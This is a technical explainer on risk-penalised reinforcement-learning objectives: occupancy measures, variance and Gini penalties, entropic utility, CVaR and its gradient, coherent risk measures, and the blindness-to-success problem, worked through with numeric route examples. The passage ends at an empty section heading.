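# Risk-penalised reward objectives for deployed policies, and the reuse of risk terms across training runs

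## What is a risk-penalised objective?

A risk-penalised objective scores a way of behaving by its average reward minus a weighted measure of its risk. The idea has a long history in finance, where Harry Markowitz in 1952 weighed a portfolio's expected return against the variance of that return. It is now also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers use such objectives to train simulated robots to avoid obstacles and language models to be helpful without producing harmful text.

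The reason to penalise risk is that an average can hide important outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a road with a longer expected travel time because it seldom has huge delays.

### Policies, returns and occupancy

Most work on the subject models the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Prashanth and Fu illustrate the model with a machine that wears out. The state is the degree of wear. A worn machine costs more to run, and in each period the owner either leaves it alone or replaces it at a fixed price. A *policy*, written π, is a rule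 that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under some assumptions about how wear progresses, the cheapest policy is to leave the machine alone until the wear reaches a threshold and then replace it.

The *task reward* is the number the agent receives at each step for doing the task. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The same policy π can, by chance, produce different returns on different runs. Its *expected return*, J(π), is the average return over runs, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

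Much of the theory of risk rests on a further quantity, the *occupancy measure* d, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

With γ = 0.9, the first step has a share of 0.1, the next 0.09, the next 0.081, and over an endless episode the shares add up to 1. Expected return is then a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ). The policy can also be recovered from d, since dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) accordingly describes the relation between policies and occupancy measures as one-to-one. However, Chehade, Bedi and colleagues point out in *TRAM*, a method for reusing trained policies under new risks, that d does not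 determine the choice of action in states the policy never reaches. Choosing a policy is therefore nearly the same as choosing how to divide time among states and actions. The spread of returns is harder to read from d, because d pools all episodes and does not record whether the bad steps are spread across many episodes or concentrated in one.

### The constrained problem and its surrogate

A *risk functional*, ρ(π), is a rule that assigns a policy one number for its risk, with higher numbers worse. The most direct way to use it is to set a limit δ:

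maximise J(π) subject to ρ(π) ≤ δ

Many methods optimise a different expression, with a *penalty weight* c that sets how much reward to give up per unit of risk:

maximise J(π) − c ρ(π)

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, proposed this penalised form for risks that depend on the occupancy measure. Chehade and colleagues adopt it for policies already trained, arguing that solving a new constrained problem at that point can take too long. They call it a *penalised surrogate* for the constrained problem. It omits the limit δ, but including the limit would not change how policies rank, because a penalty of c(ρ(π) − δ) raises every policy's score by the same amount, cδ.

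OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the difference between fixing a penalty and fixing a limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance, the car may earn more by driving recklessly when fares are high enough. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

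Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same solution as a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a problem in one variable: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε less than 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Suppose we instead minimise cos x + c sin x. For c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is at x = 0, which easily satisfies the limit but gives the worst value of cos x in the range. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight produces the point in between. This failure comes from the curvature of the problem. When the objective and the constraint are both convex (bowl-shaped), the right weight recovers the constrained solution. Zhang and colleagues obtain a convex problem whenever ρ is a convex function of the occupancy measure, but training a neural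 network is rarely a convex problem.

This criticism applies to requirements that may not be traded away. Where risk is one preference among several, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more suitable. They also exempt an older kind of penalty that applies only to risk above the limit. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) uses this form, subtracting λ × max(0, ρ(π) − δ)² from the expected return. A policy within the limit δ receives no penalty, and as λ grows the solution approaches that of the constrained problem. The plain penalty cρ(π) applies to all risk, including risk within the limit.

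### Four kinds of risk functional

The definition so far does not specify what ρ measures. The functionals used for ρ fall into four groups, based on: the distribution of returns, how often the policy visits each state, a separate harm signal, or the distance from a reference policy.

Variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean, is the classic functional of the return distribution. It rises with unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, so Prashanth and Fu also describe functionals that depend only on the bad tail. A chance constraint limits the probability of a loss beyond a set size. Value at risk is the loss that only a given small fraction of episodes exceed. CVaR (conditional value at risk) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. A higher CVaR is better, so its negative serves as the risk functional. An analyst can compute all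 of these from a list of returns without knowing how the policy produced them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a risk measure on the return conflates the specification of the task with the specification of safety. Such a measure cannot detect harm that the task reward leaves out.

Occupancy-based functionals can capture such harm if someone can specify the states where it occurs. The simplest is exposure, the share of discounted time spent in a hazard zone, calculated by summing d(s, a) over the states in the zone. Chehade and colleagues also use a logarithmic barrier, −log(τ − exposure), which grows without bound as exposure approaches a ceiling τ. With τ = 0.5, it equals 0.69 at zero exposure, 1.61 at 0.3 and 4.61 at 0.49. Zhang and colleagues list other cases, including exposure to the worst of several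 danger zones. None of these measures is the probability of ever entering a zone. Leaving discounting aside, an exposure of 0.3 could come from a policy that spends three tenths of every episode in the zone, or from one that avoids the zone in seven episodes out of ten and spends the other three entirely inside it.

A designer can instead define harm step by step, with a *cost signal* separate from the task reward, such as one unit for each collision. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which limits the expected sum of each cost. Safe RLHF applies the same scheme to language models. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as maximising helpfulness subject to limits on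 things such as toxicity, deception or privacy violations. The groups overlap, because a cost of 1 in every hazard state and 0 elsewhere has an expected sum equal to exposure divided by (1 − γ).

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a limit on expected cost gives only a statistical guarantee, because it constrains the average over episodes and a single episode may exceed it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that for damage that must never happen, the only meaningful limit is zero. If costs are never negative, a policy with zero expected cost almost surely incurs none, whereas a positive limit permits some violations and requires an arbitrary choice of how much risk is acceptable. A positive limit δ can therefore be as much of a guess as a penalty weight, which weakens the case for using limits instead of penalties.

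The remaining group measures distance from a *reference policy*, a fixed policy whose behaviour the designer trusts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ d(s, a) log(d(s, a)/d̄(s, a)), where d and d̄ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference. It is zero when the two match, grows as the policy spends more time in state-action pairs that the reference seldom visits, and is infinite if the policy visits any that the reference never does. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating d̄ from demonstrations. In their language-model experiment, Chehade and colleagues compare probabilities of the next token (a word or a piece of one) rather than occupancies. Both approaches measure departure from the reference's behaviour, which tracks harm only to the extent that the reference is safe.

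### An example with three routes

Suppose a robot has three policies, each of which follows one route to a goal.

- Route A returns 10 for certain, and the robot spends 30% of its time in a hazard zone.
- Route B returns 14 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and never touches the zone.
- Route C returns 7 for certain, and never touches the zone.

The task reward does not penalise being in the zone. Route B has a mean return of 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (−20) = 10.6. Its variance is 0.9 × (14 − 10.6)² + 0.1 × (−20 − 10.6)² = 10.404 + 93.636 = 104.04. Routes A and C have zero variance. The scores under four objectives are as follows.

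| Objective | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 10.6 | 7 | B |
| Expected return − 0.04 × variance | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10.6 − 4.16 = 6.44 | 7 − 0 = 7 | A |
| Expected return − 15 × exposure | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 10.6 − 0 = 10.6 | 7 − 0 = 7 | B |
| Expected return − 0.04 × variance − 15 × exposure | 10 − 0 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 10.6 − 4.16 − 0 = 6.44 | 7 − 0 − 0 = 7 | C |

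The choice of functional matters more here than the weights. Under a variance penalty alone, route A ranks above B at any weight above 0.6/104.04, or about 0.006. Route C never ranks first, because A has the same variance and a higher return. Under an exposure penalty alone, B ranks first at every weight, since it has the highest return and no exposure. A designer who cares about both the one-in-ten disaster and the hazard zone therefore cannot select C by increasing either penalty alone. With both penalties, C ranks first when the variance weight is above about 0.035 and the exposure weight is above 10. Limits select C more directly, since it is the only route with a variance of at most 50 and an exposure of at most 0.1.

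Penalising divergence from a reference policy gives another way to rank the routes. Suppose the robot's operators have been using a policy that takes A eight times in ten, and B and C once in ten each. Measured at the point where the routes split, a policy that always takes A has a KL divergence from this reference of log(1/0.8) = 0.22, while one that always takes B or always takes C has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. With a penalty weight of 1, the scores are 9.78 for A, 8.30 for B and 4.70 for C. Route A ranks first despite its hazard zone because the operators' existing policy usually takes it.

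### From training to use

A risk term can be applied at several stages, most commonly during training, where the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward or uses an algorithm that enforces a limit while the policy is still changing. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to include safety during learning, during deployment or both. These are separate requirements, because a risk-penalised score for a finished policy does not count the collisions that occurred while training it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires every policy executed during training to satisfy the harmlessness limits, which matters when exploration itself can do damage.

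Risk can also be considered after training, when someone chooses among finished policies. They estimate J and ρ for each candidate, as in the table above, and keep the best without updating any policy. Chehade and colleagues include an optional screen of this kind, which discards every trained policy whose estimated risk exceeds δ and stops if none remains.

The last opportunity comes while the system runs, each time it chooses an action. For every trained policy j and every action a in the current state, the method of Chehade and colleagues estimates the expected return from taking a and then following j, and subtracts c times the risk of j. It then executes the action with the highest result. The robot may therefore switch between policies, and the combined behaviour is a new policy with its own occupancy measure, so screening the separate policies does not certify it. *Latent Q-Barrier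 Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single frozen policy and shifts its action probabilities according to the remaining safety budget and a learned estimate of future cost. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the user sets the budget at the time of use, for settings such as robotics where retraining is impractical.

These later stages matter because a *deployed policy*, one already trained and in use, may face a risk that nobody had specified by the end of training. Chehade and colleagues mention new hazard maps, revised thresholds and a changed standard of behaviour for an assistant. The environment may also change. Most safe reinforcement learning enforces its constraint during training, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work on diabetes control in which policies violated their safety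 constraints on unseen simulated patients.

The three routes show what happens when a hazard map arrives after training. Suppose the designers trained with the variance penalty alone because nobody had yet charted the zone. Training gives them route A. The map doesn't change A's expected return or variance, and neither number reflects the 30% exposure, so someone has to find out where the policy goes. If A is the only policy they kept, the new penalty lowers its score from 10 to 5.5 and they have no alternative to switch to. If they also kept B, it now leads with 6.44, despite its risk of disaster. They can switch to C, the route that the combined objective favours, without retraining only if they kept that policy too. Even then, they must decide which states count as hazardous, how to estimate each old policy's exposure to them, and whether 15 is still the right penalty weight.

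## What does a variance penalty measure, and when does it mislead?

In the three-route example, a variance penalty alone ranked route A first despite its time in the hazard zone. Researchers use "variance" for two different quantities, and some train on one as a proxy for the other, so what the penalty measures depends on which variance is meant.

### Return variance and per-step variance

The variance in that example was the *return variance*, Var[G], where G is the return of an episode. The *per-step variance*, Var[r], concerns single rewards. Imagine drawing state-action pairs at random in proportion to the occupancy measure d and writing down the reward at each. If r̄ is the mean of that list, then

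Var[r] = Σ d(s, a) (r(s, a) − r̄)²

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) introduced this quantity as a risk measure and named it reward volatility in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*.

Per-step variance and return variance can differ even in two-step episodes. Suppose policy X earns +1 and then −1 in every episode, while policy Y earns either +1 twice or −1 twice, with equal probability. Under both policies, half of all rewards are +1 and half are −1, so the per-step variance is 1. Without discounting, X always returns 0, so its return variance is 0, while Y returns 2 or −2, so its return variance is 4. Per-step variance doesn't depend on whether good and bad rewards cancel or accumulate within an episode.

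Bisi and colleagues prove that Var[G] is at most Var[r]/(1 − γ)², so a policy with no per-step variance has no return variance either. The bound is loose (at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the per-step variance by 10,000). Low return variance does not guarantee low per-step variance, because large swings can cancel out, as when a stock price ends the day where it began. Bisi and colleagues prefer the per-step measure because these short-term swings are the risk that matters to a trading desk that has to report its profit every day.

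Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, think the variance of per-step rewards is a poor substitute for the variance of the return. In their maze, a robot can follow a predictable path to a goal, receiving a reward of −1 for each step. With ten steps and a goal reward of 10, the return is 0 every time, but the per-step variance is 10. Raising the goal reward to 20 increases the per-step variance to 36.4, although the path is just as predictable.

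### Entropic utility

An older alternative to subtracting the variance is to pass the return through an exponential. The *entropic utility* of a policy is

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

and for small β it is approximately E[G] + (β/2) Var[G]. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, describe what the sign of β does. A negative β produces policies that avoid risk, a positive β produces policies that seek it, and as β approaches 0 the objective becomes ordinary expected return. A variance penalty with weight c therefore corresponds roughly to β = −2c.

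The approximation is good only when β is close to zero. Route B returned 14 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. At β = −0.01, its entropic utility is 10.03 and the approximation gives 10.08. At β = −0.08, which matches the variance weight of 0.04 used earlier, the entropic utility is 2.96 and the approximation gives 6.44. The difference comes from the higher-order terms, which the approximation omits. With only the variance term, it greatly understates how much a rare large loss lowers the entropic utility.

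Granados and Pacheco illustrate the effect in a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, where each move gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −10, and the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Agents trained with β = −1 took a longer path away from the cliff, while agents trained with β = 1 walked along its edge. At β = −10, the learned values exploded and the agent could not reach its destination. Exponentials of returns easily become too large or too small for a computer to represent, which has mostly confined the entropic objective to simple tasks. Granados and Pacheco's method uses logarithms of these values and clips the updates, though they acknowledge that some instability may remain.

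### Why variance is hard to optimise

When the objective is expected return, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state (the Bellman equation), so the best action now does not depend on what the agent has already earned. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of the episode and solve one step at a time.

Variance lacks this structure. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows this with a small example. An agent can stop immediately and earn 0, or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If the return must have zero variance, a policy that sees only the current state has to decline the gamble, because its second choice cannot depend on how the gamble went, so it earns 0. A policy that remembers its winnings can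 accept the gamble, take 1 after a loss and 0 after a win, and always earn 1.

The second policy does better, but it turns down a free reward whenever it has been lucky. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that, more generally, an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, as 3, 5 and 8 do. In the matching decision problem, half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add or subtract it. Because half the returns are 0, the variance is zero only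 if the additions and subtractions cancel. A method that could always find a zero-variance policy when one exists could therefore also solve the puzzle.

Prashanth and Fu note that the discounted problem is also NP-hard, even when all the transition probabilities are known. Mean-variance methods for fixed-length episodes remain a research topic, and *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from the lack of an efficient approach.

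### The double-sampling problem

Most researchers settle for a local search instead. They describe the policy by a set of adjustable parameters and repeatedly move these a small step along the gradient, the direction that improves the objective fastest. For the expected return J, a single episode gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. If G is the episode's return and ω is the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken in it, then the average of Gω over episodes is the gradient of J.

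The return variance equals E[G²] − J², so its gradient is

∇Var[G] = E[G²ω] − 2J∇J

The last term is a product of two expectations. If we estimate both from the same episode, we get G × Gω = G²ω, whose average is E[G²ω] rather than J∇J. The whole expression then averages to −E[G²ω], which may point in the wrong direction. An unbiased estimate needs one set of episodes for J and an independent set for ∇J, which is known as the *double-sampling problem*. Luo and colleagues don't consider the need for extra episodes an obstacle when a simulator can supply them, and the simplest variance method in their experiments splits each batch in half.

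Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, avoid the second set by remembering earlier episodes. After each episode their algorithm does the following:

1. It moves a running estimate of J a small step towards the new return G.
2. It moves a running estimate of the variance a small step towards G² minus the square of the estimated J.
3. It changes the policy by a much smaller step, using the estimate of J from before this episode wherever the gradient formula calls for J.

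The policy changes slowly enough for the running estimates to keep up with it. Under some technical conditions, the method converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective. Tamar and colleagues tested it on a simulated portfolio that mixed a safe asset with one that paid more but could default and could not be sold early. The policy trained with the variance limit took less risk and earned less than the policy trained on reward alone.

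This leaves the squared return G² in the gradient, so a few episodes with large returns can dominate the estimate. Shrinking all the rewards does not help, because it shifts the balance between mean and variance and so changes the problem being solved.

### Replacing return variance with something easier

Per-step variance avoids squaring whole returns. Bisi and colleagues penalise it by giving the agent an altered reward at each step:

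r(s, a) − c (r(s, a) − r̄)²

The average of this altered reward over the occupancy measure is exactly r̄ − c Var[r], and it satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation. However, r̄ is the mean reward of the policy in training, so the altered reward changes whenever the policy does. An unbiased estimate of the penalty would also require three independent sets of episodes. Bisi and colleagues use one set and accept a bias that shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

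Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, hold the shifting part still. They use the fact that r̄² is the largest value that 2yr̄ − y² can take over all numbers y, and that it takes this value at y = r̄. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Measure the mean per-step reward of the current policy and set y to it.
2. With y fixed, train a new policy on the reward r − cr² + 2cry.

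During the second step the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy, including algorithms that learn from stored experience of other policies. If each step finds the best solution, the penalised objective never gets worse from one round to the next. But the reward used in any round contains y, the mean reward of one particular policy. Copying that reward into another training run would also copy y, which would generally be wrong for the new policy.

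The term −cr² can also make the altered reward for a good outcome negative. On the maze path with a goal worth 20, y is about 0.91. If c is 0.1, the altered reward for reaching the goal is 20 − 40 + 3.6 = −16.4, compared with about −1.3 for an ordinary step. Early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the goal, y is negative and the altered reward for the goal is even lower. Luo and colleagues report that the method found the predictable path with a goal reward of 20 but not with one of 40.

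Their own proposal goes back to the whole return and changes the way of measuring spread. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two independent episodes, the variance equals ½E[(G₁ − G₂)²]. The *Gini deviation* drops the square:

½E[|G₁ − G₂|]

On route B, the returns of two episodes differ with probability 0.18, and when they differ, the difference is 34. The Gini deviation is therefore ½ × 0.18 × 34 = 3.06, while the variance is 104.04. Doubling every return doubles the Gini deviation and quadruples the variance.

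To train on it, Luo and colleagues run n episodes, sort the returns from lowest to highest, and give episode i the weight

Σ (2j/n − 1)(Gⱼ₊₁ − Gⱼ), summed over j from i to n − 1

A positive weight makes an episode's actions more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. In a batch of ten episodes from route B that contains one disaster, the disaster has a weight of −27.2 and the other nine episodes have a weight of 0. The drawback is that every update needs a whole batch of complete episodes, while some rival methods update after each episode or even each step.

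### How the methods compare

Luo and colleagues tested these methods with ten random seeds each. Their maze has a shorter path through a red square that gives a reward of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so its average reward matches any other step's. With a goal reward of 20, the method that splits its batches reliably learned to avoid the red square. When they raised the goal reward to 40, it and Tamar and colleagues' method both performed worse, though the return variance of the predictable path was still zero. In a simulated moon landing, a safe landing gave a reward of 100, and landing on the right-hand side added noise with a standard deviation of 90. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini method got about as much reward as ordinary training and landed on the left more often.

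Granados and Pacheco ran a more recent comparison on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. They added noise to the reward whenever the robot entered a certain region, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first two robots and 7 for Ant. They again used ten seeds, and measured the average return and the percentage of steps spent in the noisy region. Their entropic method kept that percentage low, with returns comparable to those of its rivals. It did about as well overall as the method of Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, and better on Ant, the most complex robot. It also beat an earlier entropic method on every task. This ranking doesn't settle whether entropic utility is the better definition of risk, because the earlier entropic method pursued the same objective and did worse due to numerical instability.

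A variance penalty can work well in a small enough environment. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) applies one to Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, in the puddle world grid. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the return variance settled at about 500, compared with about 3,000 without a penalty. This reduced the variance by 83% and the standard deviation from about 55 to about 22, while the mean return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. A weight of 0.3 reduced the variance further but lowered the return somewhat, because the agent avoided the frozen part of the grid more than it needed to.

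In most of these tests, the experimenters create the danger by making the reward noisy in one place, so a policy that lowers the variance of its rewards will tend to avoid the danger. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), which compares nine measures of spread as penalties, acknowledges that it is difficult to modify existing environments so that risk-averse behaviour is clearly visible. The tests provide limited evidence about safety because real hazards don't necessarily show up as noise in the reward.

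### Three ways to be misled

Variance increases with unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones, so a variance penalty can score a safe policy no higher than a dangerous one. Suppose the robot finds a route D that returns 7.2 with probability 0.9 and 41.2 with probability 0.1. Its mean of 10.6 and variance of 104.04 are the same as route B's, so both score 6.44 with a penalty weight of 0.04. But B loses 20 one time in ten, while D never returns less than 7.2. D even scores below route C, which always returns 7 and therefore scores 7, although D's worst return is higher than that. Gini deviation is 3.06 for both B and D, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Entropic utility does, since at β = −0.08 it is 2.96 for B and 8.43 for D. Measures of the bad tail alone, such as CVaR, also distinguish them.

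A second problem is that harm which happens every time, as on route A, adds nothing to the return variance, even when the reward records it. Bisi and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which one course of action includes a reward of −10 and another involves only small fluctuations in reward. Both have zero return variance, so if the first has even a slightly higher total reward, an objective that penalises return variance selects it at every penalty weight. Per-step variance is about a hundred times higher for the first course, so penalising it can reverse the choice. But this penalty responds to the −10 only because that reward differs from the others, and a robot that incurred the same loss at every step would also have zero per-step variance.

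The most serious problem for safety is harm that the task reward leaves out, which Ray and colleagues raised. Their Safety Gym logs adverse events but does not include them in its reward, as Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. For training without a separate constraint, Markowitz and colleagues combine the task reward and the costs into a single number and apply their risk measure to the total. This makes the harm count, but someone has to define the costs first, and a designer who has done so could also penalise them directly.

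### The case for variance

The main argument for variance is that it requires no separate definition of harm. In finance this is often reasonable, because losing money is the harm and the reward already measures money. Tamar and colleagues add that people seem to understand variance well. Mutual funds report the Sharpe ratio (expected profit divided by its standard deviation) every year, whereas the exponent in an entropic utility has no intuitive meaning. Variance also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes, which is appropriate in some settings. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a factory process that deposits material on a surface. The engineers want to deposit as much as possible, but they also want the finished components to be alike, so a component with far too much material is defective.

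Variance is also much easier to measure than to train on. Training on it runs into the double-sampling problem when estimating the gradient, but estimating the variance of a trained policy takes only the returns from some independent episodes. The estimate can still miss rare disasters. If a policy fails once in a thousand episodes and otherwise always returns the same amount, a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, and the estimated variance is then zero.

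## How do tail-risk penalties work, and why are they hard to train on?

Measures of tail risk depend only on the worst returns, so they can distinguish routes B and D, which a variance penalty could not do. Training on them takes many episodes, because an algorithm that learns only from the worst returns discards most of the episodes it runs.

### Value at risk and CVaR

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. (Finance usually reverses the sign and quotes it as a loss.) Route B's VaR is −20 at α = 0.05 and 14 at α = 0.2. At exactly α = 0.1, any number from −20 to 14 separates the worst tenth, so we need a convention for choosing one. Hau, Delage and colleagues (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023) take the highest such number and note that some earlier work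 took the lowest.

VaR does not depend on how bad the returns below it are. If the disaster on route B cost 2,000 instead of 20, the VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 14. CVaR averages over the whole of the worst fraction, so it does respond. For route B:

- At α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists entirely of disasters, and CVaR is −20.
- At α = 0.2, half of the worst fifth are disasters and half are ordinary episodes, so CVaR is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 14 = −3. With a disaster of −2,000 it would be −993.
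- At α = 1, the average covers every episode, and CVaR is the expected return, 10.6.

With −CVaR as the risk functional, the penalised objective is J(π) + c × CVaR. With c = 1 and α = 0.1, route A scores 20, D scores 17.8, C scores 14 and B scores −9.4. Route D now ranks above C, as it should, but A still ranks first even though it spends time in the hazard zone.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the answer to a maximisation problem:

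CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(0, y − G)] }

Here y is an auxiliary threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return G falls short of it. For route B at α = 0.2, setting y = 0 gives 0 − 5 × 0.1 × 20 = −10, setting y = 14 gives 14 − 5 × 0.1 × 34 = −3, and setting y = 20 gives −27. The best threshold is 14, which is the VaR. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) notes that the maximum always occurs at the VaR, so solving the problem yields both the VaR and the CVaR. The formula is useful because fixing y leaves an ordinary expectation.

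A third way to calculate CVaR uses an imaginary opponent who changes the probabilities of the episodes to make the mean return as low as possible, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.2 the limit is 5, so the opponent raises the probability of route B's disaster from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean becomes −3. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a budget for such changes. A smaller α allows a larger budget and so produces a more cautious objective.

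### What coherence rules out

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible risk measure. A measure that meets all four is called *coherent*. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) lists the conditions as monotonicity, sub-additivity, homogeneity and translational invariance.

- *Monotonicity*: if one policy returns at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is no higher. This rules out variance, which is 104.04 for route D and 0 for route C, although D always returns more.
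- *Sub-additivity*: the risk of two returns added together is at most the sum of their separate risks. This rules out VaR. Suppose two robots take route B independently. At α = 0.15 each has a VaR of 14, which suggests 28 for the pair. But at least one of them fails with probability 0.19, so the VaR of their total is −6. Their CVaRs are −8.67 each, and the CVaR of the total is −8.27, so pooling reduces the risk instead of creating it.
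- *Homogeneity*: doubling every return doubles the risk. This rules out variance, which quadruples.
- *Translational invariance*: a certain bonus of 5 lowers the risk by 5. This rules out pure measures of spread, such as variance and Gini deviation, which do not change when every return rises by the same amount.

CVaR (with its sign reversed) satisfies all four. Wang and colleagues also state the general theorem that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst mean over some convex, closed and bounded set of reweightings. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting within the 1/α limit.

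### The gradient and its sample cost

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads directly to a training method. Let ω again be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in an episode. For any fixed function f, the average of f(G)ω over episodes is the gradient of E[f(G)]. We can therefore fix y and take f(G) = −max(0, y − G)/α. The best y moves as the policy changes, but since y sits at the top of the expression, a small movement makes no first-order difference. With y equal to the VaR, this gives

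∇CVaR = (1/α) E[(G − y) ω, counting only episodes with G ≤ y]

In practice, an algorithm runs N episodes and sets y to the return that cuts off the lowest αN of them. Each of those αN episodes gets the weight (G − y)/(αN), and the rest get zero. No weight is positive, so an update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces those in good ones.

At α = 0.05, only 50 of 1,000 episodes contribute to an update. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α compared with ordinary training, which is 20 at α = 0.05 and 100 at α = 0.01. The problem is worse with small batches. Luo and Delage update their policies after every 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the standard method learns from only two of them.

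### Blindness to success

The discarded episodes may also be the ones that contain the solution. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing the zone therefore loses 6.4 points on average, a small enough loss that the shortest path still has the highest expected return. A longer path avoids the guard and has the highest CVaR at α = 0.05.

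The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. At times, up to half of its training episodes took that path, but none of these was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the goal, so they all returned −32. The threshold y was therefore also −32, so every weight G − y was zero and the policy did not change.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to leave. If a fraction β of episodes shares the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

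n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. The result depends on exact ties among the worst returns, which are common when rewards are discrete, but theories that assume continuous rewards don't account for them. Larger batches don't help, because the bound on the escape probability shrinks as batch size grows. Starting from a policy already trained on expected return doesn't help in this maze either, because that policy takes the short path.

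The proposed remedy starts training with α = 1, so that every episode counts, and gradually lowers α to the target over the first 80% of training. It also uses a sampler that learns which conditions produce bad returns and runs more episodes under them, adjusting the episode weights to correct for the change in frequency. In the maze, the sampler makes the guard appear more often or charge more.

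Both parts were necessary. Without the gradual change in α, training still took no account of the long path. With that change but no sampler, training did take the long path into account but favoured the short one, because the early training was not cautious enough. In a driving task where the car ahead very occasionally brakes hard, the combined method improved the CVaR cost at α = 0.01 by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse on CVaR than training that ignored risk. However, the sampler requires some control over the environment, which is usually available in a simulator but much less so for a robot learning in a real street.

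### Learning from the other episodes

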